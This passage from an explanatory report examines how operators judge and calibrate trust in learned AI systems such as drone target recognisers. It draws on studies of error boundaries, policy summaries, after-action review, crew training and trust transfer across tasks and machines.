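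More snow trials reduce the dependence on the prior. With 60 successes in 100 snow trials, the two priors give estimates of 75% and 63%. The estimates still differ, but both are now well below the analyst's 84%, so the choice of prior no longer affects the decision.

### What a guarantee can cover

Some statistical methods avoid assuming a prior. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how much such methods can guarantee. It studies prediction ranges, such as a doctor's forecast that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points.

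Split conformal prediction, one method they describe, would give an error range for each estimate from a learned system that estimates the distance to a vehicle. Engineers train the system on part of their data, run it on 99 cases they held back, and rank its errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 40 metres, they report every later estimate as plus or minus 40 metres. When a new case comes from the same mix as the 99, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the true distance lies within the range at least 95% of the time, regardless of how the system works internally.

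This guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases. The doctor's forecasts could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95% of the older ones. Under a conditional guarantee, each patient's forecast would have a 95% chance of being right, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give the conditional guarantee without assumptions about the data. When features are continuous, a method that gave this guarantee without assumptions would have to produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A finite record almost never contains the exact case at hand, so the system might fail on that case even if it does well on similar ones. Ruling this out requires an assumption, such as that similar cases produce similar errors.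 *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists related impossibility results for estimates of an average outcome given the features. A success rate is such an average, so the same limit applies when an operator asks how likely the machine is to be right about one particular image.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the cases. A crude way to meet it is to widen the ranges until they are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors then fall on one group that makes up 10% of the cases, that group's error rate is 0.5% divided by 10%, or 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this, and ranges that wide may be useless.

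Guarantees are practical for groups named in advance. Engineers can rank the errors separately for snow, desert and woodland, and so guarantee 95% in each. Each group needs at least 19 held-out cases to give a finite range at 95%, and at least 99 at 99%. Groups may overlap, but a more complex set of groups needs more data.

A guarantee of the software's performance in snow is an average over snow scenes, so the software could meet it and still consistently fail on vehicles painted white. The guarantee also holds only if the mission's snow scenes come from the same mix as the test's, a condition that the new sensor broke in the Air Force case.

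### Choosing the comparison class

Someone has to decide how to group the images, and a single image belongs to many groups. Suppose a recogniser has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials in snow, 45 of 50 from a steep angle, and 1 of 2 in snow from a steep angle. If the operator has a steep view of a snowy field, the relevant success rate could be 60%, 90% or 50%, depending on which group they use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer trials.

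Two correct figures for the accuracy of the same company's cameras can be far apart, as a civilian dispute over license plate readers shows. Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 stolen-car and felony alerts from Flock Safety cameras and found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026). Flock responds that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

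Both figures can be true. If the software reads each character correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a whole seven-character plate correctly only 75% of the time. Most cars are not stolen, so misread plates can easily outnumber real matches among the alerts. An officer deciding whether to stop a car needs to know how often alerts are wrong. Flock also objects that Roseville used older cameras and mounted them higher and farther from the cars than it recommends. That may be a fair defence of the product, but it gives Roseville's officers more reason to use their own city's figure.

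Testers choosing classes for a learned recogniser should look for whatever changes its answers, which may not be what a person would notice. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a recogniser on what was left. It still picked the right one of 40 vehicle models 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Part of the apparent skill at recognising vehicles therefore came from recognising the ground around them. But in new scenes, blanking out the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

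These results suggest sorting the test images by scene as well as by vehicle, though a person would probably sort them only by vehicle. A newer model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, still relied on the background. It did so more than a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, though the two scored almost the same on the standard tests.

Testers should also define the classes before they see the results. Otherwise developers and sceptics can each choose classes that support their view of the system.

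### Conditions no test covered

For some missions, no trials have been run in comparable conditions. Engineers often fill such gaps by interpolating between tested conditions or extrapolating beyond them. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), explains that this is difficult for learned systems because a small change in input can produce a large change in behaviour, and no underlying theory predicts it.

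Shaya's angle results show how wrong an estimate for an untested angle can be. The recogniser trained at 30° scores 87.8% there and 71.0% at 45°. Extending that line predicts 54% at 60°, but the actual score is 30%. Estimating the 45° score from tests at only 30° and 60° gives 59%, which is 12 points too low. Across all of Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20 points for each 15° between the test image and the nearest training angle. This trend is a useful warning about distance from the training data, but it does not replace testing.

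A gap in the training images is harder to notice when it affects only some targets. Shaya trained a recogniser on 30 vehicle models at both 15° and 60°, and on ten others at 15° only. At 60°, it correctly identified 68.6% of images of the 30 models but only 9.0% of images of the ten, and it labelled 89.5% of images of the ten as one of the 30. When none of the 40 models had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding those images for most models made the recogniser worse on the rest. An operator who had seen it do fairly well at 60° would have no reason to suspect that it failed on particular vehicles. Shaya describes the mislabelling as confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores.

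Shaya proposes a safeguard in which the software compares an image's angle with the nearest angle in its training images of each vehicle model the image might show. If the gap is large, an analyst decides. This doesn't require a better recogniser, because the radar already records the angle. Nobody has yet shown how well the safeguard works in use, and a unit would have to choose how large a gap is acceptable.

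The desert results also stopped describing the software in use once contractors had retrained Maven's algorithms for Ukraine. And a rule based on recorded conditions can't account for conditions that nobody records. Manson gives the example of uncrewed boats with a single camera, where a drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

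## What people learn from watching a trained agent

An operator who doesn't have test results sorted by condition has to build a mental model of the system from a briefing, from watching it work, from its mistakes, and from any explanations it generates for its decisions.

Briefings, mistakes and observation all leave gaps in what operators know. A briefing covers only the faults somebody found and passed on, and Patriot crews never heard about theirs. Operators learn from a mistake only if they discover it, and a drone operator may never learn that a vehicle the software ignored was hostile. Operators who watch a system mostly see routine work. Suppose one mission in 100 takes a drone into conditions where it fails half the time. An operator who watches 100 missions has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure. After 1,000 missions, they will have seen about five, and will still have to work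 out what those failures had in common.

People can also keep a mistaken understanding of a system after getting good information about it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Tullio and colleagues in which explanations corrected some of people's misconceptions about a system but left their mental models largely unchanged.

The main experiments on how people form mental models of trained agents all used civilians, such as online workers, students and gamers. They also measured different things. People who report understanding a system may still be unable to predict what it will do, so their questionnaire answers are weaker evidence of understanding than choices they had to make.

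### Errors that people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied what makes a system's failures easy to learn. Online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Workers could not tell on their own whether an object was defective, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

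The researchers use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. The worker then made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, the worker realised that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes from then on.

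Workers earned more when the boundary was simple. A rule with one part, such as "red and square", was easier to learn than a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more rules to consider. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules like "small and circular", and ten features allow 180.

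The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never on other objects, workers still improved with practice, though they were slower to trust it where it was right. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, workers hardly improved, and the share making the best choice stayed near 50%.

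The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. On objects outside the rule it was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned an average of just 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when its errors were perfectly consistent. A worker who had found the rule but slightly underestimated Marvin would have had good reason to press the button every time. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to remove people who weren't trying. This probably makes learning look easier than it was.

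The experiment still measured whether people relied on the system when it worked, which is the right thing to measure for an operator. It also suggests why a learned recogniser would be harder for people to learn than Marvin. Bansal and colleagues point out that a machine's errors can look random to a person who uses different features. Shaya's radar recognisers drew heavily on the ground around a vehicle. An analyst who looks only at the vehicle would see the same truck recognised in one image and missed in the next, for no apparent reason.

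Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes accept a slightly less accurate system if people can more easily predict its errors. Their evidence comes from a game with planted errors, and few studies have followed up on it. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing patterns of AI error as scarce.

People who know a system's faults can work around them as well as decide when to switch it off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), which came out of a US programme on explainable AI, describes a study of combat in a strategy game. The researchers planted faults in the AI players. One fault made a player walk towards the enemy without attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants with better mental models of the AI were better at choosing when to use it. They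 could also position their own units to draw enemies out of that corner, so that the fault never came up. A drone operator who knows that a recogniser does badly from steep angles could similarly fly lower and farther to one side.

If developers already know where a system fails, they can simply tell people. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular types of cases. Its 225 participants had an AI's help in detecting fake reviews or classifying satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could improve their accuracy by helping them catch the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. A unit could write a similar briefing from test results sorted by condition, but it wouldn't cover faults that the testers missed.

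### Updates that break the picture

An operator's mental model describes the version of the system they have worked with. In a companion study (short version: *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019), Bansal's group found that replacing that version with a more accurate one can make the human-AI team perform worse if the new version fails on cases the old one got right, because people keep trusting it on those cases.

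An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a recogniser identifies every vehicle correctly in clear weather and none correctly in snow, which appears in a fifth of the images. The operator knows this, so they accept its answers in clear weather and identify vehicles in snow by eye, with 85% accuracy. Developers then retrain the recogniser. It now identifies every vehicle in snow correctly, but it is wrong about vehicles in clear-weather images taken from a steep angle, which are a tenth of all images.

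| Version and operator | Recogniser alone | Recogniser and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, operator knows its errors | 80% | 97% |
| New version, operator expects the old errors | 90% | 87% |
| New version, operator has learned the new errors | 90% | 98.5% |

The recogniser makes half as many errors as before, but the team makes more than four times as many. This is because the operator now checks the snow images unnecessarily and accepts the steep ones, which need checking.

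Bansal's group measures compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can raise it by penalising new errors on those cases during training, though this sometimes lowers overall accuracy. The alternative, shown in the last row of the table, is to ship the better recogniser and retrain the operator. This may be better for a single large update, but it is hard to repeat every few weeks. When contractors retrained Maven's algorithms for Ukraine, operators may have needed new habits as well as new test figures.

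### Choosing what to show

An operator who can't watch a system for 1,000 missions could watch a selection of revealing moments, but these are hard to choose. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) observe that in most situations a system's next action hardly matters. A car on an empty motorway can drift slightly left or right without harm, but when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, only a few actions are safe. The researchers call situations of this second kind critical states and propose showing people how the system acts in them.

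To find these states, they used a by-product of training. Some methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, also produce an estimate Q of how well things will turn out after each possible action. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q − mean Q > t

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose.

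Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use a similar formula, with the worst action in place of the average one:

importance = max Q − min Q

The two formulas can select different moments. Suppose a system has five actions, four worth 10 and one worth 0. The gap between best and average is only 2, but the gap between best and worst is 10, so *HIGHLIGHTS* would rate the moment as important and the other method probably would not. If only one action is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the gaps are 8 and 10, and both methods would select the moment. *HIGHLIGHTS* may therefore fill a summary with moments where one action would be disastrous but no sensible system would take it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure can work badly when there are many possible actions.

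### Whether viewers judge better

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers. In the first, 72 people either saw how a system playing the video game Pong acted in a few critical states or were told only that it won 95% of the time. The researchers had built the sets of states by hand so that some contained a fault. People who saw the system make a wrong move trusted it much less. Other sets lacked a critical state, a sign that the system had not identified that state as critical. This omission did not lower people's trust ratings, though it made them somewhat more inclined to take over. Almost half of those who had seen only correct moves said they would still take control in a situation like one they had watched the system handle.

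The second experiment used two trained driving systems. They crashed at similar average rates, once every 700 time steps for the better one and once every 640 for the worse one, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle. Each of the 60 participants saw both systems, through ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of ordinary driving, and then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations. Those who had seen critical states were more inclined to take over from the worse system than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference.

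This is some of the best evidence that a well-chosen summary can teach people something that ordinary watching does not. But people who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from either system, including the worse one, in situations where some of that extra trust may have been misplaced. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, since nobody had to take the wheel in time.

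Amir and Amir instead measured how well people choose between systems. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 online workers watched five short clips of each of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better one. The clips were *HIGHLIGHTS* selections, random moments or the opening moments of play. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with highlights as with opening moments, and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. Workers who saw opening moments chose worst when the gap in skill was largest. The best agent took risks early in the game, which workers apparently mistook for bad play.

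Highlights can also be repetitive, because the most important moments often resemble each other. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version of the method that avoids near-duplicates. This version helped with the hardest comparison, between the players trained for 200 and 400 games.

Viewers could not reliably tell whether they had seen enough. When comparing the players trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose more accurately after watching highlights than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short summary has left out. An operator's feeling of having seen enough of a system is therefore a poor reason to stop watching.

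Picking the better player is also a judgement of overall skill, which a unit might have to make when choosing between two drones. An operator who already has the drone must decide which missions to give it, and that requires knowing how often each situation occurs as well as how the drone behaves in it. A summary of critical moments omits their frequency by design. Some viewers in the second experiment rejected a player because they had seen it caught once. Amir and Amir conclude that a summary should also convey how likely its situations are.

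Both methods depend on the system's own estimates, which are bad if the system is badly trained. If a drone has never learned that power lines are dangerous, it may not rate approaching them as important, and the summary will leave it out. The Pong experiment suggests that viewers often don't act on such an omission. Testers could avoid this problem by choosing the situations themselves, or by using the estimates of several systems, as Amir and Amir propose.

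People also have to guess what a system will do in situations that the summary doesn't show. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) compares two ways of doing this. A viewer can infer the system's goal and predict from that, or can assume that the system will do whatever it did in the most similar clip. In the study, people used different methods in different contexts, and summaries chosen to suit the method gave better results. Predicting from an inferred goal is risky for a learned system, because a viewer who decides that a drone's goal is to avoid obstacles will expect it to avoid wires, which it may not be able to detect.

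More recent studies extend the idea to groups of machines and to written summaries. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a summary of how several agents work together with separate charts of what each agent usually does. Separate charts can mislead because each agent's most likely plan may not combine with the others into a likely plan for the group. For example, two drones might each start in the north on 40% of missions, in the east on 30% and in the west on 30%, but always split up. Separate charts would show both going north. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the joint summary, but their ratings barely favoured it, which is another reason to test people's understanding instead of asking for their opinions.

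*From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with *HIGHLIGHTS* videos and tests whether people can match a summary to the right agent in three 20-second clips. The test is objective, but people could easily pass it without understanding the agents well, because one agent pursued a goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. Operators usually have to spot much smaller differences, such as when a competent system fails in one kind of place.

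### After-Action Review for AI

Summaries leave it to the viewer to work out what the clips mean. The US Army has a procedure for that kind of work, the after-action review, which it developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader takes the unit through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it so that one person, the assessor, can judge a learned agent with the help of a facilitator. The steps are:

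1. The facilitator explains the rules of the evaluation and the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objectives.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches and describes what happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, using the agent's own explanation of its decision.
6. The assessor says what they would change, and may also say whether they would let the agent make this decision, or this type of decision, on their behalf.
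7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the assessor sums up what went well and badly.

In step 3, the assessor commits to a view before the agent acts, which makes a surprise harder to explain away. The question in step 6 is about a type of decision, so it addresses task-specific trust directly.

Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure in two small studies with a learned agent that played a strategy game. Participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. Some used the agent's predictions of the next few moves to show that the agent was wrong. The findings are mostly participants' reports of how the procedure felt to use.

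Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled test with 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. The participants all watched the same agent lose a game and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points in play. They also all saw the same explanation, a diagram showing the moves the agent had considered, the result it predicted for each, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would gain two units from a building that could make only one per round.

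The 33 people who used the review procedure earned credit for 23% of the faults on average, about three times the 8% for the 32 who didn't. They also sent in about twice as many reports, and 18% of their reports were right, compared with 12% for the others. The paper's statement that they were almost six times as likely to find any given fault refers to a ratio of odds, not of the shares of faults found.

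The 8% result shows that an explanation may achieve little on its own. These participants could see the agent's reasoning and had just had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction, yet they missed nearly all the faults. People who used the review procedure still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. Some reports that didn't match a known fault may still have been fair criticism of the agent's play, since participants were told to report anything that looked like a problem.

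Unlike the other group, the review group answered extra questions, could label the faults they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped. It measured fault-finding, which is closer to prediction than a questionnaire is, but participants didn't then have to decide when to rely on the agent. The procedure is also slow, at up to 40 minutes per decision point, so it suits a unit getting to know a system before deployment better than a crew in the middle of a mission.

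### Training a crew to expect failures

Warning people that a machine will fail doesn't necessarily help them deal with the failure. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, using 30 teams that flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The 60 participants, recruited from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, served as navigators and photographers and believed that the pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher in another room following a script, so the experiment involved no learned system and is about how people treat a machine they believe to be autonomous.

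The researchers gave ten teams each of three kinds of training:

- Control training covered the basic tasks.
- Calibration training added a warning that the pilot was "still in development" and would make mistakes, and that the crew would need to persist with it. During the practice mission the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again.
- Coordination training encouraged the crew to share information early. In the practice mission the pilot set an example by sending or asking for information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

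The teams then flew five 40-minute missions, photographing 11 to 13 targets in each. The researchers introduced equipment failures, such as the photographer's screen losing its flight data. They also introduced pilot failures, in which the pilot misunderstood messages, used the wrong speed and height, or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

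Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams did, and they photographed targets more efficiently. They were no better than the control teams at handling broken equipment, the problem the researchers had expected this training to help with. Teams with calibration training overcame no more failures of either kind than the control teams did.

On one question asked after the last mission, teams that had received calibration training agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot. A longer questionnaire showed no significant difference. The pilot followed the same schedule of failures for every team, and the study did not compare trust with the pilot's reliability, so it can't show whose trust was better calibrated. Steady trust in a machine that keeps failing could reflect realistic expectations or over-trust.

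The warning may have been too general to be useful. Crews knew from it that the pilot would fail but not when, and that kind of warning lowers expectations equally for every task. Bansal's workers improved because they learned which objects to check. The crews also had little choice about relying on the pilot, since nobody else could fly the aircraft. But they could notice a problem early and keep sending the right information, which were the skills practised in coordination training. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust would matter more where a crew can choose between the machine and another way of doing the job.

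Each group had ten teams, and each team had three pilot failures, so the results come from 30 opportunities per group. They are a reason to train crews in what to do when a machine fails, but they are weak evidence that calibration training doesn't work.

### General knowledge of AI

A military that wants better operators could also teach them about AI in general. To study how such knowledge relates to reliance, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, not the military, in nine countries. They asked participants to identify aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst, and recorded whether they followed the advice, which measures reliance and not just opinion.

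People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If learning about AI causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-trust, by moving them from suspicion to the overconfidence of people with moderate knowledge. The survey can't establish that learning is the cause, because people who already know about AI differ from others in many ways, such as education and work. It also measured general knowledge of AI, which is of little help in predicting where a particular aircraft recogniser will fail.

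*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* supports separating knowledge of a system's technology from knowledge of its behavior. In a large online study, people played a game with an AI partner and then answered questions about what it could do. Those who won more often estimated its abilities more accurately, though winning may have taught them about the partner as much as knowing the partner helped them win. The paper concludes that understanding the technology is not enough to form a good picture of such a system, and that people also have to study how it behaves.

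## How trust earned on one task spreads to another

Operators often have to judge a system on a task they have never seen it do. An operator who has watched a drone find trucks in open country may need it to find trucks in a town, and must decide how much the earlier performance counts. Some researchers study this by giving people several machines, one of them faulty. Others show people a machine doing one task and ask them about another.

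### One faulty machine among several

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. The less reliable aid lowered people's reliance on the more reliable one. Researchers call this system-wide trust, and they call the loss of trust in reliable machines the "pull-down" effect. With component-specific trust, people would have judged each aid by its own record, relying on the more reliable one and being wary of the other.

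In a system with only two aids, one unreliable aid makes up half the system. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, describe later experiments with four and eight aids. Distrust of one aid still spread to the others, even when seven of the eight aids were perfect and the other was 70% reliable. False alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

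Changes in trust do not always spread. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites experiments from the 1990s in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. When one of the plant's three subsystems began to fail, they lost trust only in that subsystem.

Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In the first, they asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video screens. The imagined failure accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings, excluding variance due to other factors. In the second, 120 people imagined a hire car, some with a faulty fuel warning light, and the figure was 33%. Both figures include ratings of the failed device itself, so they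 overstate how far distrust spread. Some of the spread may also have been reasonable, since people knew nothing else about the aircraft and might have taken the mask failure as a sign of poor maintenance.

### Four drones, one of them faulty

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report of a US Air Force-funded project, provides a better test for military use. In its main experiment, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that flew to targets and labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could look at a photograph of the vehicle for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students every drone was always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. The experimenters set these rates, so the drones were not learned systems. Some students in each group knew the drones' accuracy in advance and got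 feedback after every answer.

Students without this information rated all four drones about equally, even when one was wrong three times in ten. Informed students singled out the bad drone, but they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed students whose drones were all perfect.

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the detailed results. Among informed students, the pattern of trust across the four drones differed sharply between sets with a faulty drone and sets where all were perfect (an effect size of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1). The effect size for how often students checked the photographs was 0.17. Both numbers again combine the fall in trust in the faulty drone with the spread to the good ones, so neither measures the spread alone.

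The informed students were wrong to doubt the three good drones, because they knew that those drones never erred, but an operator of learned systems might be right to doubt the other drones after one fails. If four drones run the same trained recogniser and one mislabels trucks in snow, the other three probably will too. If the one drone has a cracked lens, its failure is little evidence about the others. Shaw makes the related point that component-specific trust may be more accurate only when the components really do different things. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) studies swarms in which each robot coordinates with its nearest neighbours, so even a hardware fault in one robot can affect how others behave.

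Making machines look different does not reliably keep distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment in which drones differed in colour, wing shape and size, and people still lost trust in all of them. They tested different voices instead, in a simulated smart home where 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms. After a faultless first session, the automation in one room dropped to 60% reliability. When a single voice assistant ran all the rooms, students' trust in every room's automation changed. When each room had its own assistant, with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty one. But students in both groups cut back their use of only the faulty automation, so a questionnaire about trust would have exaggerated the practical problem.

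Experienced operators may also be better at judging each machine separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an Air Force experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 fighter pilots each flew six simulated missions with four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the missions, one aircraft made an error. The pilots showed no significant loss of trust in the other three aircraft.

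The experiment's design made the faulty aircraft easy to identify. Mator and Piper report in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that the aircraft fell behind in formation and then recovered, and that a controller told pilots about the error if they had not reported it within 20 seconds. An operator gets no such help when a recogniser misses a vehicle without warning. The experiment also had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons himself called for replication.

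### The same machine when more is at stake

Trust in a machine can also change with the situation, even if the machine stays the same. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 people each defended one zone of a simulated airspace while an automated partner defended the zone next to it. Participants started with $50 and lost either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. Those with $40 at stake intervened in the partner's zone more often, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw suggests that high stakes can lead people to rely too little on automation and take on unnecessary work.

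The scoring rules show when stepping in made sense. A red enemy in the partner's zone was worth 50 points if the partner destroyed it, 30 if the participant did, and −30 if it got through. If the partner's chance of success was p, leaving it to the partner earned 50p − 30(1 − p) points on average. A participant who was certain to hit would earn 30 by stepping in, so leaving it was better when p was above 75%. The threshold was also 75% for the less valuable orange enemies, and it did not depend on the money at stake. Shaw does not give the partner's success rate, so it is unclear which group stepped in too often or too rarely.

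### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how a person's trust in one machine varies across tasks. They ran the same experiment, with 32 participants, on a household robot and on a self-driving car in virtual reality. The robot fetched objects and moved around a room, and the car parked and drove through junctions. Participants sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do three of them. After watching it succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, they rated the three again. Engineers had programmed the successes and failures in advance, so these were not learned systems.

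Trust carried over mostly between tasks of the same type. After participants watched the household robot do one task, their trust in it to do another task of the same type differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it to do the first. The difference was 1.78 points when the other task was of a different type.

Trust also spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people saw the car succeed at a task, their ratings for that task and for easier tasks differed by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. For household tasks, the gaps were 0.5 and 2.0, although the paper's text appears to print them the wrong way round. The effect of a failure seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

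Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about the robot in general. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot on tasks of the same type and difficulty as those they had just watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks of another type. A general questionnaire would therefore be a poor guide to whether an operator trusts a system with a new type of task.

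To predict such ratings, Soh and colleagues treat trust as a function that gives every task its own value between 0 and 1. The main version of their model works as follows:

1. A computer turns the description of each task, such as "pick and place a plastic cup", into a list of numbers. It then learns to place tasks close together when people's trust in them moves together.
2. Each task gets a starting score, which is lower for tasks that people expect the machine to find hard. An S-shaped curve converts the score into trust.
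3. The similarity of two tasks is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
4. When a person sees the machine succeed or fail, Bayes' rule moves the score of that task up or down, and a surprising result moves it further. After a first observation, every other task's score moves by the same amount multiplied by its similarity.

The researchers tested the model by removing all the ratings for one task, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the missing ratings. Their best version, which adds a neural network to the fourth step, was off by an average of 0.156 for household tasks and 0.163 for driving, or about one point on the seven-point scale. A model with one level of trust for all tasks was off by 0.195 and 0.222, so treating tasks separately moderately reduced the error.

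The model can wrongly predict how much people trust a robot when task descriptions are worded similarly. It predicted that a person who had seen the robot steer around obstacles would have 0.83 trust in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon".

### Comparing capabilities with requirements

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes each task by the capabilities it requires, because the task's name gives little information about them. A driving task might require 0.6 for sensing and 0.4 for processing, on scales from 0 to 1. The Brazilian Army partly funded the work.

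The person judging the machine does not know its capabilities, but believes that each lies somewhere between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. These start at 0 and 1. If the machine succeeds at a task that requires 0.7, l rises to 0.7, and if it fails, u falls to 0.7. In the simplest version of the model, trust in a task with requirement r is:

- 1 if r is at or below l;
- (u − r) / (u − l) if r is between the limits;
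- 0 if r is at or above u.

When a task requires several capabilities, the model multiplies the results for each one. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues designed this version for a robot judging a partner, and use a smoother curve for people. Because the model covers both people's trust in robots and robots' trust in people, *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021) discusses using it to divide tasks between them.

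In the experiment, 284 online workers rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required. They watched short videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks and rated their trust in it to do the fourth. The capability model's predictions were off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.220 for one of Soh's models and 0.280 for a model with a single level of trust.

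The comparison with Soh's model is slightly uneven because the capability model used each participant's own ratings of what the tasks required, while Soh's had only the written descriptions. Some of the improvement may come from those ratings, which an operator would have to supply. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge that needing these subjective ratings is a drawback.

### One drone in both models

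Suppose an operator watches a drone with a learned recogniser find a truck hidden under trees, a task the operator considers hard. The drone's next job could be finding a truck on an open road, finding one on an open snowfield, or landing in a strong wind.

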